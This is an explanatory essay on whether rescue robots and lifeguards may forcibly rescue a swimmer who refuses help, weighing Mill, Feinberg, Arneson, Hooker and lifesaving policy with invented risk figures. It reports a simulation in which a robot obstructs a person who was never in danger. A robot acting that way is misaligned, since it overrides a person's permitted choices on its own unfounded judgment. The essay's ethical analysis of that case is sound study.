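# Rescue robots and people who refuse rescue: harm, autonomy and how to decide between them

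## What is the conflict when a swimmer refuses a rescue robot?

Rescue robots search for people in danger, bring them aid or carry them to safety. Much of the research on their ethics concerns whom to save first. In the simulation that *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes, for example, a user assigns a rescue vehicle to one victim while others wait elsewhere with their own deadlines. The vehicle's program must decide whether to keep to its assignment or divert to another victim. Sundvall et al. (2023) studied the moral standards people expect of robots that make life-saving choices. A different conflict arises when the only person in danger is a swimmer who refuses rescue. The duty to prevent harm, which favours pulling her out of the water, then conflicts with the duty to respect her decision to stay in.

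### The case and its numbers

An adult is swimming 400 metres offshore as a storm rises. A rescue robot reaches her, and she tells it to leave her alone. This is a refusal, meaning a statement or gesture that turns down rescue or help. The robot can leave, override her refusal by pulling her out by force, or stand by. Standing by means staying close without touching her, ready to rescue her if her state or her decision changes. The robot estimates her risk of death at 30% if it leaves, 8% if it stands by and 2% if it uses force. These numbers are invented for illustration.

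If the robot did not stand by, respecting her refusal would raise her risk of death by 28 percentage points. Standing by removes 22 of those points, so if the robot can stay nearby and still respect her refusal, the increase is only 6 points. That is still six more deaths among a hundred such swimmers, which is a lot, but justifying a forced rescue by a 6-point increase is a different argument from justifying it by a 28-point one.

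The 8% also depends on the robot pulling her out once she can no longer swim. If the robot still had to obey her refusal at that point, it would let her drown, and standby would be safer than leaving only because she might change her mind first. All three figures cover only deaths. A robot that grips a struggling person in breaking waves could dislocate her shoulder, and the 2% doesn't include such injuries.

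### Six swimmers who give the same answer

Very different people can tell a rescue robot "leave me alone", and most of the disagreement about the case depends on which of them the swimmer is.

- An informed strong swimmer knows the forecast and her own limits, and she accepts the risk.
- Another swimmer is clear-headed but underestimates the storm. She expects the wind to drop within the hour, and it will not.
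- A third is confused by cold. She answers the robot, but she cannot hold on to what it tells her for long enough to weigh it.
- One swimmer wants to die.
- One refuses the machine but would accept a human rescuer.
- The last refuses while she is lucid and then loses consciousness.

The robot's three estimates are the same for every swimmer when they refuse, except that 30% is surely too low for the swimmer who wants to die. Once the last swimmer is unconscious, she will almost certainly die if the robot leaves her.

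These swimmers differ mainly in how much authority their refusals have. Autonomy here means a person's authority to decide about her own life and body. Ho's *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* follows a common definition of paternalism as interference with someone against her will, on the ground that it will benefit or protect her. Soft paternalism permits this only when her choice is not sufficiently informed, voluntary and competent, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism sometimes permits it even when the choice meets all three conditions. A soft paternalist can therefore intervene for the swimmer who has misread the storm, if only to correct her, and for the one whose mind the cold has clouded. The second swimmer lacks decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant facts, and to communicate a choice, when she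 must make it. Only a hard paternalist can justify dragging the informed swimmer out for her own good. The swimmer who wants to die is harder to classify because people disagree about whether such a wish can be competent.

One could even deny that force would violate the autonomy of the swimmer who underestimates the storm. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) analyses autonomy through action plans, which specify what a person intends to do and under what conditions. Coercion violates her autonomy when it is inconsistent with her plan. Pulling the swimmer out of an unsafe sea would therefore conflict with a plan to keep swimming whatever the weather, but not with a plan to keep swimming as long as the sea is safe. This seems right about some people, but almost nobody states her plans in full, so a rescuer who wants to intervene can nearly always justify it by reading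 a safety condition into them.

The swimmer who objects to the machine has not refused rescue. She has refused a rescuer, and the practical question is whether a lifeguard can reach her before she tires. Ho argues that her distinction may also have moral substance: a human helper can have a reason to assist that a robot lacks, even when the person waves the help away. (His own example is a woman who has fallen on some stairs, which is a good deal milder than a storm.)

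If the swimmer passes out, the robot might rescue her on the basis of *presumed consent*, the usual name for treating someone as willing when she has not said so. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), a paper on consent between people and robots, notes that search-and-rescue robots must often act quickly to prevent a larger harm, but warns that presuming consent begins to erode personal autonomy. The problem is harder here than with an unconscious stranger because this swimmer has already refused rescue. The robot can no longer ask whether she meant her refusal to cover the moment when she could not keep herself afloat.

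### Three duties in place of one

Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics combines two duties that sound alike, doing no harm and preventing harm, and trying to program them shows how much they differ. In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot and a human on a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, some of which were lava. They defined injuring the human as moving onto her tile, allowing harm as letting her move onto a dangerous tile, and inaction as not trying to stop her. Under these definitions, the duty to do no harm restricts the robot's own movements, while the duty to prevent harm requires it to interfere with the human's.

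In one variation, Alvarez and colleagues moved the human's goal so that her route passed close to the lava but never crossed it. The robot still tried to block her. It had no information about where she was going, only about which way she faced and how near the lava was, and she had no way to override it. It kept the duty not to injure and acted on the duty to prevent injury, but it obstructed a person who was in no danger. The simulation lacked a third duty, to respect the human's decisions.

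The same gap appears in a more mathematical form in search planning. Marques, Escribano Macias and Angeloudis (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue*, choose a search path for a rescue craft by minimising a quantity J, which can be written as

$$J = \int_{0}^{T}\left(1 - \frac{S(t)}{N}\right)dt$$

where N is the number of people to rescue, S(t) is the expected number saved by time t, and T is the length of the search. Every person still in the water adds to the penalty at every moment. With a single swimmer, the expected number saved by time t is just the probability that she is out by then, so J becomes the expected time that she spends unrescued during the mission. Applied to a swimmer who refuses, this objective favours hauling her out at once. That is no criticism of the formula, which its inventors devised for shipwrecked migrants who want help as fast as possible.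 It is, though, a fairly pure case of harm minimisation, the duty to choose the action that leaves people with the least expected injury or death, and it has no term in which a refusal could appear.

With the duties apart, the three options look like this:

| Option | Risk of death | Not injuring her | Preventing injury | Respecting her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 30% | Kept | Neglected | Kept |
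| Stand by | 8% | Kept | Largely met | Kept as to rescue, though she also asked to be alone |
| Use force | 2% | At risk in the struggle | Met as far as possible | Breached |

Force is the only option that can breach two duties at once. If the robot breaks the swimmer's wrist while pulling her out, it has both injured her and overridden her refusal, and the only duty in favor of force is the duty to prevent a worse injury. On the account in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, the two breaches overlap, because a serious injury interferes with so many of the victim's plans that inflicting one is itself an extreme violation of autonomy. "Safety against autonomy" is a slightly misleading name for the conflict, because some of the safety considerations also count against force.

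The duty to respect decisions also needs a limit. The swimmer has authority over her own body but not over the robot or the surrounding sea, so the robot may stand by even if she objects. The duty may also depend on how much danger she is in. The philosopher Tom Sorell, writing in The Conversation in 2017, argued that a care robot should let an elderly person take a steep walk and risk a fall, since she may rationally prefer that to a life under constant monitoring. He thinks respecting her also means not telling others what she does. But he claims this only for competent decisions that lead to minor injury. A 30% risk of death is well outside that limit, so applying his argument to a swimmer in a storm would need further justification.

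### True dilemmas and hard choices

Philosophers use "moral dilemma" more narrowly than most people do. In the strict sense, someone faces a dilemma when she has two obligations, can meet either but not both, and neither outweighs the other. A man who misses a meeting to pull a child from a lake has conflicting obligations but doesn't face a dilemma, because saving the child is obviously more important.

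The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, who together programmed a toy robot to remind patients to take their medicine, use the term "dilemma" more loosely. In their part of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they write that a true dilemma requires two or more *prima facie* duties to conflict. A *prima facie* duty is one that holds unless a weightier duty outweighs it in the case at hand. Their example is a care robot whose patient asks for a fourth glass of wine. They expect an ethical principle learned by the machine to resolve the case, with the doctor's instructions as an important input. If the doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, the robot contacts her and does not pour. In the strict sense, this is a hard choice rather than a dilemma, because it has a right answer. It is also easier than the swimmer's case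 in one respect, because the care robot only withholds a service, whereas a robot that rescues an unwilling swimmer has to take hold of her.

Whether strict dilemmas exist is controversial. The best-known argument against them starts by supposing that the robot ought to pull the swimmer out and also ought to leave her in the water. If it ought to do each, it ought to do both. But an agent can only be obliged to do what it can do, and the robot cannot do both. So at least one of the two obligations is not real. Defenders of dilemmas have to reject one of the premises, and each is hard to reject. Their strongest evidence is that remorse seems fitting whichever way a person chooses. A lifeguard might feel that he had wronged the swimmer if he dragged her ashore, and equally if he let her drown. Opponents reply that regret is appropriate here but guilt is not.

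A robot's designers don't need to resolve a good part of this dispute, because several of the six cases are hard simply because the robot lacks information. If it could establish that the cold had impaired the swimmer's capacity to decide, her refusal would lose most of its authority and the conflict would mostly disappear. If it could convince the over-optimistic swimmer that the wind will not drop, she might climb aboard. The time for gathering information or persuading a swimmer is limited, since Marques and colleagues note that hypothermia can kill in as little as 30 minutes and drowning within minutes. The informed strong swimmer is the best candidate for a strict dilemma, since more information about her only confirms the conflict. Even her case may not be one, if a competent refusal takes priority over rescue. Better sensors will not settle whether it does, and a program that leaves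 the question open still results in one of the options in the table.

### What rescue machines can do at sea in 2026

Much of the existing equipment cannot override a swimmer's refusal. Some drones drop an inflatable float beside the swimmer, who then has to take hold of it. She also has to take hold of a remote-controlled buoy such as EMILY, which dates from 2010. *Design and Control of the "QuadBoat"* (Zhang, Huang and Qian, 2026) describes EMILY as the first robust remotely operated surface vehicle for drowning rescue. The paper also covers SWIFT, a small craft that carries flotation support through coastal waters and surf at up to 12 knots (it would cover the 400 metres in a little over a minute), and ROAZ, a catamaran that finds victims with infrared and colour cameras and deploys survival capsules. If a swimmer ignores what such a machine brings her, her refusal takes effect even though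 nobody has decided that it should.

Other aircraft only search. Marques and colleagues plan for drones with thermal cameras to locate people in the Mediterranean, and for boats, helicopters or other drones to bring the aid. A person appears in the thermal image as a bright patch, and a patch of about five by five pixels is enough to detect her. An image that small would not show whether she was waving for help or waving the drone away.

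The conflict arises only if a robot can lift people out of the water against their will, and the QuadBoat is an early step towards such a machine. It is a surface vehicle with four legs, each ending in a small hull with a thruster, and it straddles a floating object and lifts it from the water. Zhang and colleagues tested it ten times on foam blocks in an indoor pool, where it succeeded seven times, and ten times on a mannequin outdoors, where it succeeded five times. Printed markers helped the camera recognise the target, and successful runs took about two minutes on average. The researchers attribute the weaker outdoor results to wind, waves and sunlight on the water, though there was no storm. A person on shore steered the boat to the target and back by remote control, and only the close tracking and the lift were automatic.

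The robot's rated load is 20 kilograms, so it could not lift an adult, whether or not the person wanted to be rescued. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, it would need more than eight minutes to travel 400 metres in calm water. Zhang and colleagues write that a drowning person may suffer lasting disability or death within five to ten minutes.

The robot in the swimmer case is therefore hypothetical in its strength, its seaworthiness and its ability to carry out a whole rescue without a human operator. Its judgement is even more hypothetical. *When Exceptions are the Norm* lists what a robot would need to handle consent properly, including an understanding of the person's capacity to consent and a way to make sure she has the information to decide. The QuadBoat's camera locates its target by a printed tag, and the boat could not distinguish a lucid refusal from a confused one or estimate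 a particular swimmer's chance of dying. For now, the person holding the remote control would have to make those judgements.

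## When does a refusal of rescue bind the rescuer?

A refusal binds a rescuer when it makes it wrong to rescue the person by force, even though force would leave her safer. Philosophers developed the main accounts of when this happens with human rescuers in mind, such as police officers, doctors and passers-by. Suppose, then, that a lifeguard in a boat reaches the swimmer. Like the robot, he estimates her risk of death at 30% if he leaves, 8% if he stands by and 2% if he uses force.

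### Mill's unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that others may advise, instruct, persuade or avoid an adult in matters that concern only him, but may not force him. Mill applies this rule to a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. Mill sees no real loss of liberty in this, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might hold, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and let him cross. Mill makes an exception for children, the delirious and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

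Under this bridge rule, whether a rescuer may use force depends on whether the man knows of the danger, how certain the harm is and his state of mind. The lifeguard has time to speak to the swimmer, and a 30% risk of death is far from certain. He may therefore warn her, even though she asked him to leave her alone, but he may not haul her out unless the cold has clouded her mind. Mill defends compulsory warning labels on poisons because a buyer cannot wish not to know that his purchase is poisonous, and the same seems true of a swimmer and the forecast.

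Mill doesn't explain what others may do to a man who has heard that the bridge will certainly collapse and steps onto it anyway. In *Harm to Self*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) reads Mill as letting the man go, since a fully warned man's decision is his own business. That fits Mill's definition of liberty, because a man who wants to fall is doing what he wants. But Mill limits the duty to warn and then stand back to cases where harm is possible but not certain. He also respects voluntary choices because they are evidence that the person finds the result desirable or at least endurable, and other evidence can outweigh that. The ambiguity matters a great deal for a swimmer who wants to die, though hardly at all for one who accepts a risk.

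### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

Feinberg developed the bridge example into a general theory, the best-developed version of soft paternalism. His subject is the criminal law, and Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, doubts that Feinberg ever took a position on what one private person may do to another for that person's good. But some of Feinberg's examples apply to individuals. He allows a policeman "or anyone else" who sees a man about to chop off his own hand to use force to stop him.

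Voluntariness comes in degrees. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a chapter that reprints a 1971 essay, Feinberg says a person assumes a risk fully voluntarily when they know all the relevant facts and are under no coercive pressure. Compulsion, misinformation, excitement, clouded judgement and immature reasoning make the choice less voluntary. The least voluntary case is a man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs thinking it is salt. He has chosen to eat salted eggs, so anyone who knocks the plate away protects him from his ignorance rather than from his choice.

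The swimmer who has misread the storm resembles him. She chose to swim believing that the wind would soon drop, but it won't. If the lifeguard tells her so and she doesn't believe him, the bridge rule wouldn't let him do more. Feinberg, however, discusses a patient who wants a drug and insists that it won't injure him, though his doctor says it will. Feinberg presumes that the patient, as a layman, is wrong about the medical facts, and concludes that taking the drug would be substantially less than voluntary. If the same reasoning applies at sea, the lifeguard could override a swimmer who has heard the forecast and rejects it.

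Arneson objected that this would make an action nonvoluntary whenever someone misjudges the best means to her ends. Feinberg replied by separating mistakes of fact from mistakes about one's own values. If the swimmer overrates how much she will enjoy the next hour, she has a right to make that mistake, but a right to confuse arsenic with salt would be useless to anyone. The distinction works for the arsenic but is harder to apply to the swimmer's opinion of her own stamina, which is partly a factual belief and partly self-confidence that is part of her character. If she puts her risk of death at 20% and the lifeguard puts it at 30%, it would be strange to say that she doesn't know what she is doing.

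The result also depends on which circumstances the rescuer takes for granted. Feinberg describes a prisoner, nine years into a fifty-year sentence, who agrees to a dangerous medical experiment in return for release after ten years. His agreement is not voluntary compared with a free man's choices, but it may be if his imprisonment is taken as given. Similarly, almost nobody in a storm refuses rescue voluntarily compared with a rested adult on the beach, but a cold, tired and somewhat frightened swimmer's decision may be perfectly sound given that she is already in the water. For Feinberg, the right comparison depends on the purpose of the inquiry, and he thinks that questions of legal validity normally call for comparison with ordinary circumstances. This gives extra weight to anything the swimmer decided before she went in.

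A rescuer may also start by presuming that a stranger in danger has made a mistake. Feinberg thinks we owe strangers this presumption until we have checked, because people who cross unsafe bridges or swim in badly polluted water more often do so by mistake than by choice. The same is probably true of people who swim far out in a rising storm. In his 1971 essay, Feinberg first required the man with the ax to prove to a tribunal that he was calm and competent, but immediately wondered whether this was too much to ask. By 1986 he had decided that requiring such proof would be a dubious way to respect the man's autonomy; someone must establish the facts, but it need not be the man himself.

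The question is whether the choice is really the person's own, not whether it is wise. Even a bad reason helps, because it makes a puzzling choice intelligible. A swimmer who shouts that she has trained in worse seas for twenty years has done much to rebut the presumption that her refusal is not really her own. No tribunal can hear her case 400 metres offshore, so she has to make it in a short conversation over the noise of the wind.

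### A standard that rises with the risk

Arneson reports that Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary when the harm it risks is larger or harder to reverse. A careless refusal of sunscreen can therefore bind a lifeguard, but a refusal of rescue from drowning must be much more voluntary to do so.

The reasoning is easiest to see as a comparison of two errors. The lifeguard may respect a refusal that was not really the swimmer's choice, or he may override one that was. Let p be the probability that her refusal is voluntary, L the loss from the first error and W the wrong done by the second. Respecting the refusal has the lower expected cost when

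$$pW \geq (1-p)L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \geq \frac{L}{L+W}.$$

If the two errors are equally bad, he should respect any refusal that is at least 50% likely to be voluntary. If wrongly leaving her is nine times as bad, he needs to be 90% sure. The threshold rises with L even if the swimmer's state of mind stays the same. He can lower it by making it less dangerous to leave her in the water. Suppose L is nine times W if he goes away, and shrinks in proportion to the added risk of death. Standing by cuts that added risk from 28 percentage points to 6, so L falls to about 1.9 times W and the threshold to about 66%.

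Critics object that rising standards let the rescuer's values influence the decision, because no measurement gives the ratio of L to W. A lifeguard who sees no point in swimming in a storm and thinks survival matters above all could set the ratio at 99. He would then need 99% certainty before he respected a refusal, which nobody can reach in breaking waves. He could override every swimmer who disagreed with him and sincerely claim that he was only checking whether she had made up her own mind.

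A rising standard also has the odd result that a swimmer could be competent to accept a tow to shore but, in the same minute and the same state of mind, not competent to refuse one.

Much of the oddness disappears if higher stakes require stronger evidence of capacity rather than greater capacity. The swimmer's capacity is the same whichever answer she gives, but a mistake about it could lose her one swim if she says yes and perhaps her life if she says no, so it makes sense to check the "no" more carefully. Feinberg himself draws this distinction when he discusses conduct that people rarely choose voluntarily. He thinks graver harms in such cases call for stricter evidence of voluntariness, but not necessarily a higher level of it. This is easier to defend than his more general claim that a grave harm requires a more voluntary choice.

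The point about the rescuer's values still holds in a weaker form, since someone has to decide how bad each error is. But that person is judging death and force, and doesn't need an opinion about whether swimming in storms is worthwhile. Most swimmers agree that death is very bad. Arneson notes that Feinberg counts continued life among the "welfare interests", the things a person needs in order to pursue almost any plan. The safeguard is to set the ratio in advance, for all swimmers, at a level that a clear and steady refusal can meet. If no answer she could give would persuade the lifeguard to leave her in the water, he isn't applying soft paternalism.

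### Releasing the rescuer from his duty

So far the refusal has competed with a duty to rescue. Another line of argument removes the duty altogether. It develops the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means roughly that nobody wrongs a person by something to which she consents, and it goes like this:

1. A rescuer who can save someone at little cost to himself has a duty to save her.
2. He owes this duty to the person in danger, and she is the one he wrongs if he ignores her cries for help.
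3. People can release others from the duties owed to them, as a lender can forgive a debt.
4. The swimmer understands her danger and voluntarily tells the rescuer to leave her alone.
5. So the rescuer no longer has a duty to save her.
6. She still has a right that nobody seize her, so he may not save her by force.

If a swimmer releases a lifeguard from his duty to rescue her, he may leave her in the water. The release doesn't by itself make it wrong to rescue her by force, just as forgiving a debt doesn't forbid the borrower to pay it. If force is wrong, it is because the swimmer still has a right over her own body. Someone could therefore accept that she has released the lifeguard and still think he may pull her out, if they also think a large enough benefit can outweigh that right.

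Feinberg supports several of the steps. He argues, against a long common-law tradition, that the law may reasonably require easy rescues. He also thinks that a setback counts as a "harm", in the sense that can justify criminal laws, only if it wrongs the person who suffers it, so a setback she consents to does not count.

The claim most open to objection is that the rescuer owes his duty only to the swimmer. If she has young children, they have an interest in her survival, and she cannot waive it for them. Even Mill would force an idle father to work if there were no other way to make him support his children. But this argument would justify a forced rescue for the children's sake, which isn't paternalism, and it would not apply to a swimmer without dependants. Others believe the duty to preserve life is not owed to anybody in particular, so nobody can waive it. But most of them also think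 a patient may refuse an operation that would save his life, and they need to explain why.

The argument works well for the swimmer who accepts the risk, but her release covers less than it seems to. Feinberg distinguishes a person who harms himself directly from one who runs a risk in pursuit of something else. The swimmer has accepted a 30% chance of drowning so that she can swim, but she hasn't chosen to drown. Unless she says otherwise, she has released the lifeguard from the duty to interrupt her swim, but not from the duty to grab her if she goes under. He can therefore stand by in case she does, without disregarding her refusal.

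The swimmer who wants to die releases him from both. If the argument works for the risk-taker, it seems to work here too, because none of its steps depends on the swimmer's motive. *A Right of Self-Termination?*, which expresses unease about the right to die, observes that people claim this right in much the same terms as the right to smoke. Some libertarians accept the conclusion. They hold that an adult owns herself as fully as she owns her car, so she may destroy either, and others may not forcibly prevent a death she consents to.

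One way to resist this conclusion for the swimmer in the storm is to question whether her choice is voluntary. In his 1971 essay, Feinberg wanted to presume that a wish to commit suicide is nonvoluntary until someone shows otherwise. By 1986 he thought that people kill themselves for such varied reasons, some rational and some not, that the intention alone supports no presumption either way. Holding the person while others inquire is instead justified because death is grave and irrevocable. In open water, though, the lifeguard can hardly hold the swimmer for an inquiry without pulling her out.

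Arneson points out, in a well-known complaint, that a strict right of personal sovereignty would forbid him to restrain a suicidal brother about to jump off a roof. Soft paternalism answers part of this complaint by allowing him to restrain his brother before asking about the choice. He may not restrain him indefinitely once it is clear that the choice is informed, competent and settled. Many people will find even this limit unacceptable, though it is easier to accept after weeks of careful inquiry than after two minutes on a roof.

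### The case for force

Hard paternalists think the lifeguard may sometimes pull out even the informed swimmer. Arneson argues that no right is absolute, because the same right can protect something large or something trivial. For example, the right not to be shot still protects a man falling from a skyscraper, when a bullet would shorten his life by only a second or two. Likewise, paternalism ranges from a seat-belt law, which takes very little from anyone, to a theocracy that dictates every important choice. Arneson regards an absolute refusal to interfere as fanaticism when interference frustrates a person's self-determination only slightly and the good at stake for her is enormous. Forced rescue can look like such a case, because the swimmer loses part of an afternoon and her risk of death falls by 28 percentage points.

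This argument shows that the right to refuse rescue isn't absolute. If the swimmer were certain to die for five more minutes in the water, it would be hard to insist that her preference settled the matter. But the argument doesn't show that her actual refusal is outweighed. Dragging her into a boat is more intrusive than a seat-belt law, and the lifeguard can secure most of the benefit by standing by, so the force has to be justified by the remaining 6 points. For the swimmer who wants to die, the interference isn't slight, because it defeats the decision that matters most to her.

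Arneson also argues that soft paternalists give voluntariness too much weight. People can live well without ever choosing carefully, or deliberate at length and still ruin themselves. He adds that some people are worse at choosing through no fault of their own, and a rule against helping people who choose badly harms them most. He also makes the opposite objection, that soft paternalism protects autonomy too little. If autonomy is like national sovereignty, as Feinberg suggests, it should include the freedom to act on delusions, since a country may not send troops into its neighbour to correct a foolish economic policy. A reckless person may endorse her own recklessness, so it is unclear why her refusal should lose its authority because she didn't think it over.

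A soft paternalist can answer that voluntariness matters because it is the best available sign that a decision belongs to the person whose life is at stake. That is enough to distinguish a swimmer confused by cold from an informed one, but Arneson seems to be right that it doesn't make a sharp cutoff on the scale of voluntariness decisive.

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) also defends coercion, on the grounds that people reliably misjudge the means to their own ends, so coercion can give them more of what they want. This is a powerful argument for overriding a swimmer who has misread the storm. The informed swimmer has made no such error, so a lifeguard who overrides her must reject her ends.

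The most ambitious argument for force appeals to autonomy itself. Mill argues that a man cannot validly sell himself into slavery, because we respect his choices for the sake of his liberty, and this choice would give up all future use of it. Mill concludes that he is not "free not to be free", and thinks the reasoning applies far more widely. On this argument, death ends liberty even more completely than slavery does, so a lifeguard who cares about the swimmer's autonomy should override one decision to let the swimmer make thousands more.

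This argument treats autonomy as a quantity to maximise, but a refusal has force because the swimmer has authority over her life now. If preserving future choices always justified coercion, rescuers could force climbers off mountains and take cigarettes from smokers. The comparison with slavery is also imperfect, because a slave still has a will that his owner overrides, while a dead person has none. And Mill argues that the law should refuse to enforce the slavery contract, not that anyone should seize the man before he signs it.

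As in the slavery case, an earlier decision should still not trap the person who made it. Mill notes that a slave's situation no longer has the presumption in its favour that his staying voluntarily would give it. A swimmer who changes her mind must therefore be able to get help, whatever she said ten minutes before. The argument from future autonomy is weaker still for a swimmer who merely accepts a risk, since by the lifeguard's own estimate she will probably survive.

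Other critics of hard paternalism worry about its effects. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, who defends it under seven conditions, lists the four standard objections he considers strongest: the slippery slope, the claim that each person is the best judge of her own good, the developmental value of making choices, and the oppression of individuality. Most of these are stronger objections to a general policy than to a single rescue. Lifeguards who ignored every refusal might stunt people's capacity to choose, but one forced rescue won't.

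The claim about the best judge bears directly on the swimmer, but it has to be considered separately for each factor in her decision. Feinberg's considerations for judging whether a risk is reasonable include the probability of the harm, its seriousness, the chance of achieving the goal, the value of that goal to the person, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. The lifeguard may well know more than the swimmer about the probability of drowning, but he knows almost nothing about what the swim is worth to her.

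### Autonomy as a conflict between plans

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, the mathematician and ethicist John Hooker (2018) offers a different test. He calls it unethical to adopt an action plan that one is rationally constrained to believe is inconsistent with another agent's *ethical* action plan. He bases this on the idea that reasons are universal. If I think certain reasons justify overriding your decision, I must accept that they would also justify your overriding mine. I would then be deciding to do something while endorsing your blocking it.

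*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, which Hooker wrote with Tae Wan Kim and Thomas Donaldson, puts the test for consistency in symbols. Let F be the lifeguard's action of pulling the swimmer out, and Q his reasons for it. Let S be her action of swimming on, and R her reasons. Turned round into a test for conflict, the condition is that his plan clashes with hers when

$$\Box\,\neg M(F \land S)\quad\text{and}\quad\Box\,M(Q \land R).$$

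Here M means "it is physically possible that", and the box means that rationality requires the lifeguard to believe what follows. So there is a conflict only if he has to believe both that the two actions exclude each other and that both sets of reasons could apply at once.

Hooker's example is a pedestrian who decides to cross the road if no car is coming. A bystander who pulls her away from a car she hasn't noticed doesn't violate her autonomy, because her plan didn't cover this situation. The same is true of a lifeguard who rescues a swimmer who means to stay in only while the sea is safe. The informed swimmer's case meets both parts of the condition, because she can't keep swimming while the lifeguard hauls her out, and her reasons for swimming already allow for the storm. Hauling her out would therefore violate her autonomy, provided that her plan is ethical.

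The difficulty comes from that proviso, which leaves unethical plans unprotected. In a footnote, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* counts a plan as unethical if it fails either of two tests. The generalization test requires that the agent's reasons could still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. The watch thief fails it because shops would lock up their watches if everyone stole them. The informed swimmer probably passes, since her swim would still be possible if other strong swimmers did the same.

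To pass the utility test, she must be able to rationally believe that her action will produce at least as much total expected utility as any other ethical option. Suppose she is 40 and can expect to live another 40 years. If staying in the water alone carries a 30% risk of death and leaving it carries a 2% risk, she loses about 11 expected years of life by staying. Even with the lifeguard standing by, she loses more than two. She would have to be able to rationally believe that one swim is worth that loss. A strong desire to swim wouldn't be enough, because utility in this account means something intrinsically valuable, such as happiness, rather than whatever a person happens to prefer. She will probably fail the test, in which case her plan doesn't count as an action plan and dragging her ashore doesn't violate her autonomy.

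So an account designed to protect autonomy barely protects the informed swimmer. Like hard paternalism, it allows force whenever her choice is imprudent enough, but on the grounds that such a choice isn't autonomous. Arneson's version is more candid, since he admits that a right counts against using force.

Hooker does require coercion to be minimal, so it may prevent only the unethical behaviour. The lifeguard could take the swimmer to the beach but not lock her in the clubhouse until the weather improved. This limits what he may do to her after the rescue but doesn't protect her decision to stay in the water.

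Hooker's principle of implied consent is more promising. A person implicitly consents to interference if we must attribute to her an intention to interfere with others in the same circumstances. Hooker uses this principle to justify tying up a burglar who would do the same to someone wrecking his own house. Similarly, a swimmer who would drag another informed adult out of the sea despite a refusal has little ground for complaint when the lifeguard does it to her, but a swimmer who respects such refusals has given no implied consent. The natural way to repair Hooker's account would be to give this principle more weight and to exempt plans that endanger only the planner from the utility test. The account would then protect the informed swimmer, for much the same reasons as Mill's.

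### What the views imply for the six swimmers

All of these views permit force to rescue the swimmer confused by cold. They also agree on rescuing the unconscious swimmer if her refusal did not clearly extend to drowning. If it did, soft paternalism can forbid the rescue. On Arneson's account, a person's present self has authority over her future, so a voluntary decision can bind others even after she can no longer repeat it. "Leave me alone", shouted by someone swimming strongly, is much too vague to bind a rescuer if she later starts to drown.

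If the rescuer is again a robot instead of a lifeguard, a swimmer who refuses because she objects to machines has released only the robot from the duty to rescue her. She still has a claim on a human rescuer, and the robot should help her get one. The views differ on cases where no person can arrive in time. In the table, "binds" means that the rescuer may not use force but may always warn the swimmer and stand by.

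| Swimmer | Bridge rule | Soft paternalism | Waiver argument | Hard paternalism | Action plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and strong | Binds | Binds once her choice is clearly voluntary | Binds while she can swim | Force if the benefit is large enough | Force if her plan fails the utility test |
| Underestimates the storm | Binds after a warning | Force if she cannot be corrected | No valid release while she is mistaken | Force if a warning fails | Force if she planned to swim only in a safe sea |
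| Confused by cold | Force | Force | No valid release | Force | Force if she has no coherent plan |
| Wants to die | Unclear when death is certain | Force to allow an inquiry; binds if the choice proves voluntary | Binds if voluntary, even as she drowns | Force in most cases | Depends on the utility test |
| Refuses only the machine | Binds the machine | Binds the machine if her choice is voluntary | Releases the machine but not a human rescuer | Force by the machine if nobody else can come in time | Force if waiting for a person fails the utility test |
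| Loses consciousness | Rescue | Rescue unless her refusal clearly covered this | Rescue unless her release clearly covered this | Rescue | Rescue unless an ethical plan of hers covered this |

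## What do lifesaving practice and the law say about people who refuse rescue?

Lifeguards and coastguards already meet people who refuse help, and they have to act before anyone can determine how voluntary the refusal is. Their professional guidance strongly favours rescue. The law varies more, and the same refusal could legally bind a rescuer off Cornwall but not off Massachusetts.

### The lifesavers' default

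The International Life Saving Federation, the profession's world body, sets out its position in *Lifesaving and Ethics*, a policy its board first approved in 2006 and last renewed in 2022. The policy lists seven principles, starting with autonomy, which the Federation defines as "total personal control over what is done to one's body". The others are beneficence, non-maleficence, justice, context, responsibility and respect for the system of governance one has accepted. The Federation adds that none of the principles is necessarily absolute and calls beneficence the very core of lifesaving, so the order isn't a ranking.

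The Federation acknowledges that saving a "sane but determinedly suicidal person" from drowning denies that person the autonomy of their own decision. It divides the rescuer's choice into two questions, whether a rescue is desirable at all and, if so, how much danger the rescuer should accept. It answers the first question yes "in most cases" for a person who makes yet another suicide attempt in full possession of their faculties, though it considers the question legitimate and often very real for those who know the person. For people who keep swimming outside the flags on patrolled beaches and then get into trouble, its answer is "almost always" yes.

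The Federation's only reason for the second answer is the altruism and traditions of the profession. That explains why lifesavers say yes, but a tradition of rescuing people can't show that it is right to rescue those who object. The Federation gives no reason in the case of the suicidal swimmer. It does mention that a lifesaver who holds back may face legal action, but that gives him a reason to be careful and has nothing to do with what he owes the swimmer.

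Rescuing people who swim outside the flags is easy to justify. Nearly all of them want help by the time they are drowning, and (as with the waiver argument) accepting a risk is not the same as accepting death. The Federation also says that a lifeguard on duty has an implicit moral contract, and often a legal obligation, "to guard and to keep safe". This gives the lifeguard good reason to watch the informed swimmer closely but little reason to seize her, because people can usually decline a service that someone has agreed to provide. The policy contains no example of a person who is still swimming well and tells the lifesaver to go away.

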